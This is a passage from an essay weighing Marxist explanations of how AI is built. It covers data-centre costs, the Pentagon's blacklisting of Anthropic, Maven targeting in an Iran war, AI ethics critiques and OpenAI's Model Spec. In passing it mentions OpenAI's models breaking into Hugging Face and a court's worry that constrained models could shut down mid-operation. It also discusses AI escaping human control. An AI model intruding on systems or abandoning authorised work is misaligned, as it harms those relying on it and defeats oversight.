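The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Generating their electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Li notes that data centres use about 21 per cent of Ireland's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed twelve times as much.

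Some of Li's other figures are too high. Li cites an IEA projection that data centres could use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026, but that was the top of a range that included cryptocurrency mining. Li also repeats a 2023 estimate by Pengfei Li and colleagues that twenty to fifty questions to ChatGPT take half a litre of water, or 10 to 25 millilitres each. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.26 millilitres. Google left out the water used by power stations, which the older estimate counted, but most of the difference probably comes from better chips and models.

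Li would reply with the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper computing likewise creates more demand for it. Google's data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, which is consistent with the paradox. But Li calls the paradox a structural feature of capitalism, and it has not always held for data centres. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6 per cent more electricity. Capitalist firms ran data centres in both periods, so the difference must come partly from how fast demand grows.

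Climate targets are a cleaner test, because companies set them voluntarily and growth made them harder to meet. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but by 2024 its emissions had risen by more than 23 per cent. Google aimed to reach net zero by 2030, but its emissions rose by 11 per cent in 2024. Google's spending on clean electricity cut the emissions from powering its data centres by 12 per cent that year, so the target had some effect. But neither company slowed its building programme to meet its target.

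Data centres also affect the public through electricity bills and pollution. In the electricity market that serves thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, power companies pay generators in advance to be available. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of these payments for 2025–26, or 63 per cent, to present and expected demand from data centres. Utilities pass such charges on to households. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre for months without a permit. The county approved fifteen of them in July 2025, after residents and civil rights groups had objected to the pollution.

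Public pressure has changed some of this. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, after opposition to new sites spread across the United States. Ohio regulators had already required new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. An economist would see these as ordinary corrections to a market that had left out a cost. They also fit the Marxist prediction that companies will bear such costs once law or organised pressure makes them.

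### Can the claim be tested?

AI companies sometimes sacrifice profit for the public interest. OpenAI delayed a finished model, and Anthropic gave up Pentagon business in early 2026 rather than drop its limits on military use. Hardly any Marxist would argue that companies never do this, although Li comes close.

A more careful Marxist would say that companies sacrifice profit only as far as competition allows. But any sacrifice a company survives can then count as one that competition allowed, so a pause of any length fits the theory if the company stays in business. Appealing to reputation has the same weakness as explaining free models as investments.

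The claim that AI companies put profit first can be tested if it predicts when they will give up a safeguard. It should predict that they do so when a rival catches up or declines to adopt the same safeguard, even if the danger has not changed. Company policies offer some evidence of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead.

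A company would provide evidence against the claim that AI companies put profit first if it kept an expensive safeguard for a year or more while rivals without one took its customers. The OpenAI Foundation could also provide such evidence by overruling OpenAI's managers on a profitable release. Internal documents from the state lawsuits could support either side, since they may record what executives expected a safeguard to cost and why they adopted or rejected it.

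Once OpenAI and Anthropic are listed on the stock market, as planned, their managers will answer to many more shareholders and will no longer risk spoiling the sale. If METR still has its access two years later and has published something that hurt the share price, the desire for a smooth listing cannot have been the only reason for that access.

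## Is capitalism the cause, or would any society build AI this way?

Governments, as well as investors, put pressure on AI companies. They buy AI, control exports of the chips it needs and can blacklist developers. The main rival to the Marxist account is that states compete for military and political power, and would race to build AI even if nobody could make money from it.

### Racing without profit

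The atomic bomb is the best precedent for states developing a major technology without a profit motive. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and expected no financial return. The Soviet Union, which had abolished private industry, tested its own bomb in 1949. The Americans had feared that Germany would get the weapon first, and the Soviet leaders feared an American monopoly.

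The pressure on states to compete resembles the pressure Marx described among firms, because a state that holds back may fall behind, whatever its rulers want. But a firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt, while a government can pay for weapons that never earn anything as long as it can tax or borrow.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that many people in Washington believe the United States is in a decisive race with China for artificial general intelligence, and that the winner will gain a permanent strategic advantage. He thinks the competition is real but doubts key parts of this view. In January 2026, the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, launched a strategy to make the United States the "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

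Military spending on AI models is small next to private investment, though. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or up to $800 million altogether. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta put about 450 times as much into capital spending that year, so companies would still have built the data centres without the Pentagon's contracts.

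Someone who thinks the state is in charge can reply that Washington doesn't need to pay for the race, because private companies run it faster and at their own expense. Profit would then be a means to national power. That reply is convincing only if the government can steer the companies when profit and national power conflict, as it tried to do with Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

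Anthropic's military contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar terms. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth declared Claude a risk to the department's supply chain. Officials received orders to remove it within 180 days.

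On 1 May the War Department announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, attributes Anthropic's absence to the dispute over safety restrictions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the department had not disclosed the terms. She cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would make Anthropic give way. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model, and whether anyone had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr.

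The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. A federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Hegseth had also blacklisted Anthropic under a second law, and in September a Washington appeals court upheld that designation two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic puts the lost business in the billions of dollars. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

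A government that simply served the AI companies would not have inflicted such losses on one of the most valuable. The government also could not make Anthropic obey, because Anthropic had enough civilian customers to refuse. Hegseth's power over the other companies came partly from competition, since each knew that a rival would take the work.

Google has faced the same pressure over a longer period. In 2018 more than 4,000 of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, and Google let its contract lapse. In February 2025 the company withdrew its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and fifteen months later it was on the Pentagon's list.

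### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir, an American software company, supplies the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme Google left. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in the first month.

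One of the first day's strikes destroyed a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time, according to The Next Web. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

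Profit explains little about why commanders wanted to hit 1,000 targets in a day. A state-owned arsenal with the same software could have received the same orders. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Companies build what the buyer wants, and here the military wanted speed. Speed didn't win the war. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

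### The Marxist reading: imperialism

Marxists then ask why the United States fights such wars. *Progress for Whom?* (Sinha, 2026), published in the weekly paper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), treats the Pentagon contracts, Anthropic's exclusion and the bombing of Iran as parts of one system, in which the state "serves capital".

Lenin argued in 1916 that giant companies outgrow their home markets and that their governments then fight over territory, raw materials and customers on their behalf. If he was right, rivalry between states is a form of capitalist competition, so the race with China cannot be an alternative to capitalism as an explanation for how AI is built. The state buys the companies' products, such as Maven, and protects the companies by securing minerals or keeping out foreign rivals.

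The New Left Review essay *After AI* predicts that technology companies will present the race with China as an existential challenge in order to win political support and military contracts. It also connects the demand for energy and rare earths with Washington's seizure of Venezuelan oil and its claims on Greenland. Outside Marxism, Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) makes a similar point about contracts. It suggests that after a crash, American companies could turn to autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis to survive, because government spending is reliable.

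Sinha's version is too simple, because the US government and the companies have each influenced the other's decisions. Besides blacklisting Anthropic, the government required a licence in April 2025 to export the chips Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. Nvidia lobbied hard, and by August the government had agreed to allow sales in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue.

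Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, put it better, describing the state as the representative of the national capital as a whole, which must sometimes act against individual capitalists. But almost any policy can then count as a service to capital. The geographer David Harvey's theory is easier to test. In *The New Imperialism* (2003), he distinguishes a territorial logic of power, which states pursue, from a capitalist logic of accumulation, and says they can conflict. This fits the Nvidia case well, but accepting it means accepting much of the rival explanation, because states then have aims that don't come from business.

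In 1977 the sociologist Fred Block explained why the two sides so often cooperate anyway. Officials depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue, so investors have influence even without lobbying, which is called the structural power of capital. This put little pressure on Hegseth, because the contracts Anthropic lost went to other American companies and investment continued.

### China as a test

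China has a ruling Communist Party, state planning and private AI companies. If capitalism causes the AI race, a country that isn't capitalist should develop AI differently. Whether China is a test of this claim depends on whether it is capitalist, which Marxists dispute.

Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, describe how the recommendations for China's latest five-year plan make AI a central driver of modernisation. The government wants to embed AI in every sector, and supports data centres and domestic chip design to make that possible. The Marxist economist Michael Roberts, quoted in *After AI*, argues that China plans its technology to benefit the whole economy, whereas a few private companies control American AI "and for them, profitability is key". Roberts doesn't regard China as capitalist, because the state controls the banks and the largest enterprises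 and can direct investment.

Some evidence supports his contrast. To build up a domestic chip industry, Chinese regulators told large technology companies in 2025 to stop buying some Nvidia chips, although the companies wanted them. Chinese models have also come close to American ones with far less capital spending.

Other Marxists think China is capitalist. The sociologist Eli Friedman argued in *Why China Is Capitalist* (2020) that most Chinese people depend on selling their labour power and that production is for profit. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Ho-fung Hung argues in *Clash of Empires* (2022) that the conflict with the United States is a rivalry between capitalist powers, much like the one between Britain and Germany before 1914.

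Some who call China state capitalist draw on Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist who said the same of the Soviet Union in the 1940s. He argued that military competition with the West forced Soviet officials to accumulate heavy industry at the expense of consumption, just as competition forces a firm to reinvest. A state could therefore behave like a capitalist without private owners. But on this theory every state in an arms race is capitalist, so no arms race could be evidence that something other than capitalism was the cause.

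Roberts is right that Beijing can overrule companies, but that doesn't mean it plans for public need. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and that the companies they hired then developed more new software, including commercial products. Chinese rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", a requirement that a company interested only in sales would have no reason to add.

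China therefore gives more support to the state explanation than to Roberts's. Its mix of ownership differs from America's, but it is also racing to develop AI, and its government adds political control. The evidence is imperfect because Chinese companies also compete for profit and Beijing is partly reacting to American chip restrictions.

### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union is a clearer case because it had no private computer companies. Its engineers built computers for missile defence in the 1950s, and in a March 1961 test one of these computers guided a rocket that destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead. Soviet researchers also did some civilian AI work, including the chess program Kaissa, which won the first world computer chess championship in 1974.

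The Soviet Union struggled to build civilian computer networks. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed linking thousands of computer centres to manage the planned economy. *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), by the historian Benjamin Peters, describes how ministries protected their own information and budgets from the scheme. The finance minister opposed it at a Politburo meeting in 1970, and the leadership approved only a reduced version. By then the government had decided to copy IBM's machines for general use.

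The Soviet Union, a state without capitalists, built advanced computers quickly when its generals wanted them, and slowly when they would have served ordinary users or threatened officials. It is easier to imagine the Soviets building a version of the Pentagon's Project Maven than a ChatGPT free for anyone to use. Markets don't fully explain American success. Pentagon money and cooperation among universities produced the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while Soviet ministries competed with each other.

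*Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay on left critiques of AI, cites the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's view that interests in domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus", so changing who owns the technology would not be enough to end domination. The IBM design that the Soviets copied worked for their planners much as it did for American corporations. This may mean that computers are fairly neutral between economic systems, or, as Marcuse would have said, that both systems wanted to administer people from above.

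### Does serving capital explain AI?

Sinha calls military AI "the technology fulfilling its function under imperialism". This is a functional explanation, which accounts for something by its effects. Biologists, for example, explain birds' hollow bones by saying that they help birds fly. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1978 that Marx's theory of history has the same form. On his reading, a system of ownership exists because it helps production develop.

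Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist sympathetic to parts of Marxism, objected that useful effects may be accidents. Natural selection explains birds' hollow bones because birds with lighter skeletons left more offspring. Elster thought a functional explanation of a social pattern needed a similar loop, in which the pattern benefits some group without the people involved intending or recognising it, and the benefit keeps the pattern going. If they intend the benefit, their intentions explain the pattern and no functional explanation is needed.

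Suppose AI makes lawyers easier to replace, which helps the partners of law firms. The partners might have bought it for that reason, as Cyrus McCormick bought moulding machines to break a union. Or firms whose lawyers had less bargaining power might have made more money and driven out the rest. Or everyone might have bought AI to write briefs faster, and the lawyers' loss of bargaining power was a side effect. The partners benefit in all three cases, so a Marxist cannot tell from the benefit alone which explanation is true.

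Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know how it works. If factories grow larger in the industries where size cuts costs, and stay small elsewhere, the savings probably explain the growth, whether managers planned it or smaller firms went bankrupt. The same test is possible for AI. If developers build tools that are profitable for owners and neglect equally useful tools that aren't, profit probably explains the difference.

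That supports the Marxist explanation of which AI products spread, and competition also provides the feedback loop Elster asked for in that case. It doesn't support the claim that AI exists because capital needed it, since researchers worked on neural networks for decades before the technology made money. Explaining AI by the needs of the state has the same problem. Language models have military uses, but Google's researchers designed the transformer to improve translation.

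The strike on the school in Minab is the hardest case for Sinha, who says the harms are not aberrations. Nobody in Washington or at Palantir gained from it. Commanders' demand for speed and the little time left to check targets explain the strike more convincingly than the idea that the deaths serve a function.

### Is catastrophic risk an ideology?

Marxists also disagree about the warning that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Many treat it as ideology, a set of ideas that protects the powerful. In *Beyond the Hype*, Costello (2026) writes that companies surround their models with mystique to sell them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Morley (2023) compares believers in imminent superintelligence with sects that expected the second coming of Christ.

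The best argument on this side is that talk of a future AI catastrophe misdirects attention and blame. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, written before ChatGPT appeared, argues that such talk discouraged people from dealing with AI already in use, such as police facial recognition. Such talk also presents AI as acting by itself, which hides the people who own and direct it, an example of what Marx called commodity fetishism. Warnings of catastrophe can also help sell AI, because they make it sound powerful enough to replace workers such as call-centre staff.

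But the warning's usefulness to the companies is weak evidence, as it was in Sinha's argument. It doesn't show why people believe the warning, or that it is false. The book that did most to popularise the warning, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Some of the people who take the warning most seriously want the companies shut down. The danger has also become less speculative since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

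A Marxist who accepts that AI is dangerous can explain why competition makes the danger worse. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the left should take the threat seriously, partly because it comes from companies racing for profit. Marx made a similar point about overwork when he gave "Après moi le déluge!" as the capitalist's watchword and compared employers to speculators who know a crash is coming but hope it will hit someone else.

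For example, a company worth $2 billion might earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model without further testing, with a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the gain. But the owners can lose no more than their company, so their own expected loss is only $200,000. They will release the model unless conscience or the law stops them, and even if they wait, a rival may release its own model without waiting.

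Liability rules could close that gap within one country, but they work less well when the government is in a race itself, because a government that fears losing a war has its own reason to remove safeguards. In upholding Anthropic's blacklisting, the appeals court accepted Hegseth's worry that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

Removing private profit doesn't remove danger either. Soviet officials learned in 1983 that lowering the control rods in one type of nuclear reactor could briefly increase its power. They didn't correct the fault or properly warn the operators, and three years later the fault helped destroy the reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed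 at least 66 people.

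## Can AI ethics restrain AI companies?

Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk are reasons to want rules for dangerous technology whoever owns it. Most people who work in AI ethics, the study of what developers and users of AI ought to do, roughly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and employment among the field's main themes, and a company could make progress on any of them without a change of owner. Many Marxists think the field therefore helps the companies without helping the public.

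### What ethicists have changed

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. It misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Within seven months all three companies released new versions, which cut the error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had left out, still misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of darker-skinned women. No law required the improvement, so publicity from the study probably caused it. The companies also risked little by making it, because more accurate software is easier to sell.

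Ethicists argue that developers have duties because they know things that other people cannot check. The engineer who designs a bridge is responsible for it even where no law covers it, and a developer who discovers that a hiring model marks women down is in a similar position. She can cite a published principle when her manager wants to release the model anyway.

Impact assessment makes this duty routine by requiring an organisation to describe a system's likely harms before using it. Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before automating decisions about the public. The questionnaire score places the system on one of four levels, and at the top two a human must make the final decision.

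Ethics staff can sometimes stop a sale. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on the advice of AETHER, its committee on AI ethics. He did not name the customers, so the claim is hard to check. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw a tool meant to read people's emotions from their faces.

### From principles to law

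Companies mostly began their work on AI ethics with lists of principles. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations.

| Principle | Guidelines that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
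| Solidarity | 6 |

Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2020 and found that the most common principles, such as privacy and fairness, were those engineers could turn into mathematics or software. Hardly any discussed care, welfare or ecology. By then AlgorithmWatch had counted 167 sets of guidelines worldwide.

Ethics principles seem to have had little effect by themselves. In a 2018 study, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 168 software developers and students a set of ethical problems, after showing some of them the computing profession's code of ethics. Seeing the code made no difference to their answers. Ville Vakkuri and colleagues surveyed 211 software companies and reported in 2020 that AI ethics guidelines had not notably affected practice.

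Governments have since turned some principles into law. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's 2019 guidelines, and his job was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. He wrote afterwards that other members, many of them from industry, had the phrase removed and the red lines softened into "critical concerns". But the EU's 2024 AI Act bans social scoring, and companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act exempts military AI, including autonomous weapons.

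Companies have moved from short principles to long written rules for chatbots and other models. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world now publish documents describing how their models should behave, but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

### Steinhoff's argument

Metzinger called the softened guidelines "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to improve a firm's image or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (Tafani, 2022) similarly treats much of AI ethics as mystification and links it to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that apply to it.

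James Steinhoff, who co-wrote *Inhuman Power*, agreed with this charge in 2023 but thought it incomplete. Many ethicists don't work for technology companies, and some oppose them. Research on companies' environmental claims also suggests that the public is not easily fooled. He argued that AI ethics also helps the companies accumulate capital.

Steinhoff begins with a point on which Marx and Milton Friedman agreed, that competition punishes firms that put other goals before profit. He concludes that companies cannot adopt ethical rules that cost them profit, so ethicists' attempts to reconcile ethics with capital cannot succeed.

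But people who work in AI ethics need salaries and grants. A researcher who says the problem can't be solved makes her work pointless and may lose her industry funding. Studying problems that companies can fix without changing their business is safer. Steinhoff thinks companies plan outside research this way without giving orders, like the intellectual monopolies Rikap describes.

Steinhoff borrows Shoshana Zuboff's account of how surveillance spreads, in which a company starts collecting data somewhere new and people get used to it. When critics object, the company makes superficial changes and carries on in a form the criticism no longer seems to fit. In Steinhoff's view, ethicists supply companies with ideas for these changes.

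A 2020 report from the University of California, Berkeley, had praised Steinhoff's two main examples. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages until November. Steinhoff points out that other companies did not take up the practice. After ChatGPT's success in 2022 they raced to release chatbots, and Google's gave a wrong answer in its first public demonstration.

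The other example is AETHER, whose seven working groups let Microsoft's employees raise ethical concerns with management. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, which worked to build the company's principles into products and had raised concerns about an image generator. According to a recording of an earlier meeting, a vice-president told the team that the priority was to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed".

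### Does ethics always cost too much?

Steinhoff describes his paper as theoretical and says that empirical research should follow. His claim that ethics and capital are incompatible by definition is the easiest part to question. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. It would spend $500,000 to remove a bias against women if customers who feared discrimination lawsuits would otherwise cancel contracts worth $2 million. But suppose the software can also reject people who seem likely to join a union, and customers pay $3 million a year for that feature. Steinhoff is probably right that few managers would drop it voluntarily. If a law banned the feature, every company would have to drop it, and none would lose customers to a rival that kept it.

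The costs of ethical conduct therefore depend on customers, courts and laws, all of which people can change. If capital ruled out ethics by definition, the English factory laws could not have worked. Steinhoff could reply that workers won those laws through politics, but John Fielden, who took the Ten Hours' Act through Parliament, owned one of the country's largest cotton firms and had denounced the factory system for years. Competition limited what he could do in his own mills, so he pressed for a law that bound his competitors too.

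Some evidence suggests that companies influence researchers. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading universities in 2021 and found that large technology companies had funded more than half of those whose funding they could trace. This shows that researchers depend on company money, but a study of whether the money steers their research would have to compare the questions that funded and unfunded researchers choose. Gebru is a partial counterexample. Google forced her out in December 2020 in a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, which she wrote with Emily Bender and others, though Google said she had resigned. A year later she founded her own institute with money from charitable foundations.

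Steinhoff's GPT-2 example was also a poor test of whether a company will give up profit, since OpenAI had no commercial product to delay. In 2026 OpenAI did have one, and it held back a finished model because the model's behaviour did not meet the company's standard.

Other evidence since 2023 supports him. OpenAI promised that year to give a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention before launches, lost their contacts when managers reorganised teams, and took personal risks by raising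 concerns.

Outside pressure worked better at Microsoft. In May 2024 the company announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes pictures of users' screens every few seconds so that they can search their past activity. Security researchers showed that a thief could easily read the stored record. Microsoft then encrypted the record, made the feature opt-in, and postponed the general release until April 2025. Microsoft kept Recall, which fits the pattern Steinhoff describes, but the change was more than superficial because users who never turn it on have no pictures for anyone to steal.

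In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The *Guardian* and its partners had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft said that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for Israel's military, and Microsoft had fired several of them. The company applied its existing rule on surveillance only after journalists exposed the breach, and it continued the rest of its business with the military.

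### Ethics bashing and power-aware ethics

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 that critics of ethics washing could fall into "ethics bashing", treating ethics as nothing more than company boards and codes of conduct. She argued that moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons, and that people need it to judge technology policy, including companies' own use of ethical language. Accusing companies of ethics washing is itself a moral criticism, since it accuses them of hypocrisy.

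In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the German philosopher Mühlhoff (2025) tries to combine philosophical ethics with a critique of AI companies. He wants ethicists to first examine how a technology came about, whose interests it serves, who gains power from it and which business models drive it. Only then should they make moral judgements, but he insists that they make them, because endless self-questioning leaves political action to others. For him the central ethical question is whether a society wants to allow certain companies to build a technology with certain effects. He argues that it is the companies' values that need aligning, and that this requires regulation.

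Mühlhoff agrees with Steinhoff about much of the existing field. He says that researchers who find biases and measure fairness give the industry a free service unless they also confront the profits behind the injustice. The face-analysis study is a good test of this claim. Its results helped three companies improve their products, and more accurate face recognition also improves surveillance. But the errors harmed people too, and Buolamwini used her findings as evidence when she campaigned for legal limits on police use of the technology.

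Mühlhoff recommends seeing AI as a network of data, users, workers and machines because this view "opens up a critical viewpoint", and he says explicitly that his reason is not that it is truer. This is a weakness, because a company could defend a flattering definition of AI in the same way, by saying that it opens up investment. His argument would be stronger if he based it on the facts about data workers and business models, which support his view. Marxists would add that he trusts the state to control the companies, even though the American government punished Anthropic for limiting the military use of its model.

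### Does exploitation mean injustice?

Some Marxists reject AI ethics altogether. *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), an essay in the online magazine &&&, describes it as "bourgeois morality", meaning norms that make capitalism seem natural. The essay has two tests for an ethical question about technology: whether it takes the existing economy for granted, and whether it would lose its point if society owned the means of production. According to the essay, making hiring software fair fails both tests because it only distributes "access to wage exploitation" more evenly.

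The second test is too quick. A socialist health service would still have to choose surgeons from applicants, and software that marked women down would still treat them unfairly. Patients would also want to know who was responsible when a diagnostic system made a mistake, even though common ownership might remove the reason to hide it.

The &&& essay draws on Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), in which he mocked socialists who concentrated on fair distribution. He thought that the ownership of production determines how goods are distributed, so it made little sense to complain about distribution and leave ownership alone. This raises an old dispute about whether Marx thought capitalism was unjust at all.

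The American philosopher Allen Wood argued in 1972 that Marx did not consider capitalism unjust. On Wood's reading, each economic system has its own standards of justice, and a transaction is just if it fits the system. Slavery is unjust by the standards of capitalism, which depends on free contracts, but wage labour is not. A chatbot worker who sells her day for $200 and adds $400 of value has received the full value of her labour power. Marx wrote that such a case was good luck for the buyer, "but by no means an injury to the seller". Wood thought that Marx condemned capitalism for other reasons, such as the servitude and insecurity it imposes on workers.

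G. A. Cohen replied in 1983 that Marx also called the capitalist's gain robbery and theft. The wage contract is legal, so the gain cannot be theft by capitalism's own rules, and Cohen concluded that Marx must have had in mind a standard that does not depend on the economic system. Stealing is wrongly taking what belongs to someone else, so a system based on theft is unjust.

Norman Geras, a British political theorist, reviewed the dispute in 1985 and sided mostly with Cohen. In the passage Wood relied on, Marx considered the wage contract by itself, as a fair exchange between buyer and seller. When Marx looked at production over time, he saw employers paying workers out of wealth workers had already produced, and he called the exchange a mere appearance. Geras concluded that Marx did think capitalism unjust, but did not realise that he thought so.

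Geras's conclusion best explains both sets of passages, and Marxist writing on AI needs it. If Wood is right, a Kenyan data worker paid the going rate suffers no injustice, and a Marxist could object only to her poverty and lack of power. If exploitation is always unjust, a highly paid AI engineer is also a victim of injustice. Few Marxists would treat the two cases as equal. To explain why the data worker has the stronger claim, they need judgements about need and hardship that the concept of surplus value does not contain. The &&& essay ends by calling for a conception of justice free of bourgeois ideology, which would require more ethics.

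### OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies' written rules for their models are a newer form of AI ethics. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the absolute prohibitions had not changed. OpenAI removed a section that told the model to "love humanity" because it regarded the section as guidance on style.

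Some of the rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) could cost the company money. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The model should answer that the free plan may be enough, and pushing the upgrade breaks the rules. If sales pressure persuaded one more in a hundred of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to pay $20 a month, OpenAI's revenue would rise by about $1.9 billion a year. The rule costs less than that, since pushy answers would drive some people away. OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to train the model's answers for the benefit of users and not for revenue.

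Other passages fit Steinhoff's account better. The 2025 version lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its three goals, along with empowering users and preventing serious harm. Under this version, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company on request without raising ethical questions. OpenAI argues that a model with its own views on what is good for society would put the company in charge of everyone's morality. This is a serious argument, but the policy also suits a company that sells to businesses of every kind.

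A Marxist would focus on whose intent the model follows. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, the businesses that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users come last. If a call centre installs a GPT assistant that reports its staff's pauses to their managers, the employer outranks the employee using it, so the assistant should refuse her request to leave out a pause. The 2025 version of the Model Spec justified giving businesses this freedom by saying that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". But the call-centre worker can't avoid the assistant as easily as a shopper can leave a website with an annoying chatbot, because she would have to leave her job.

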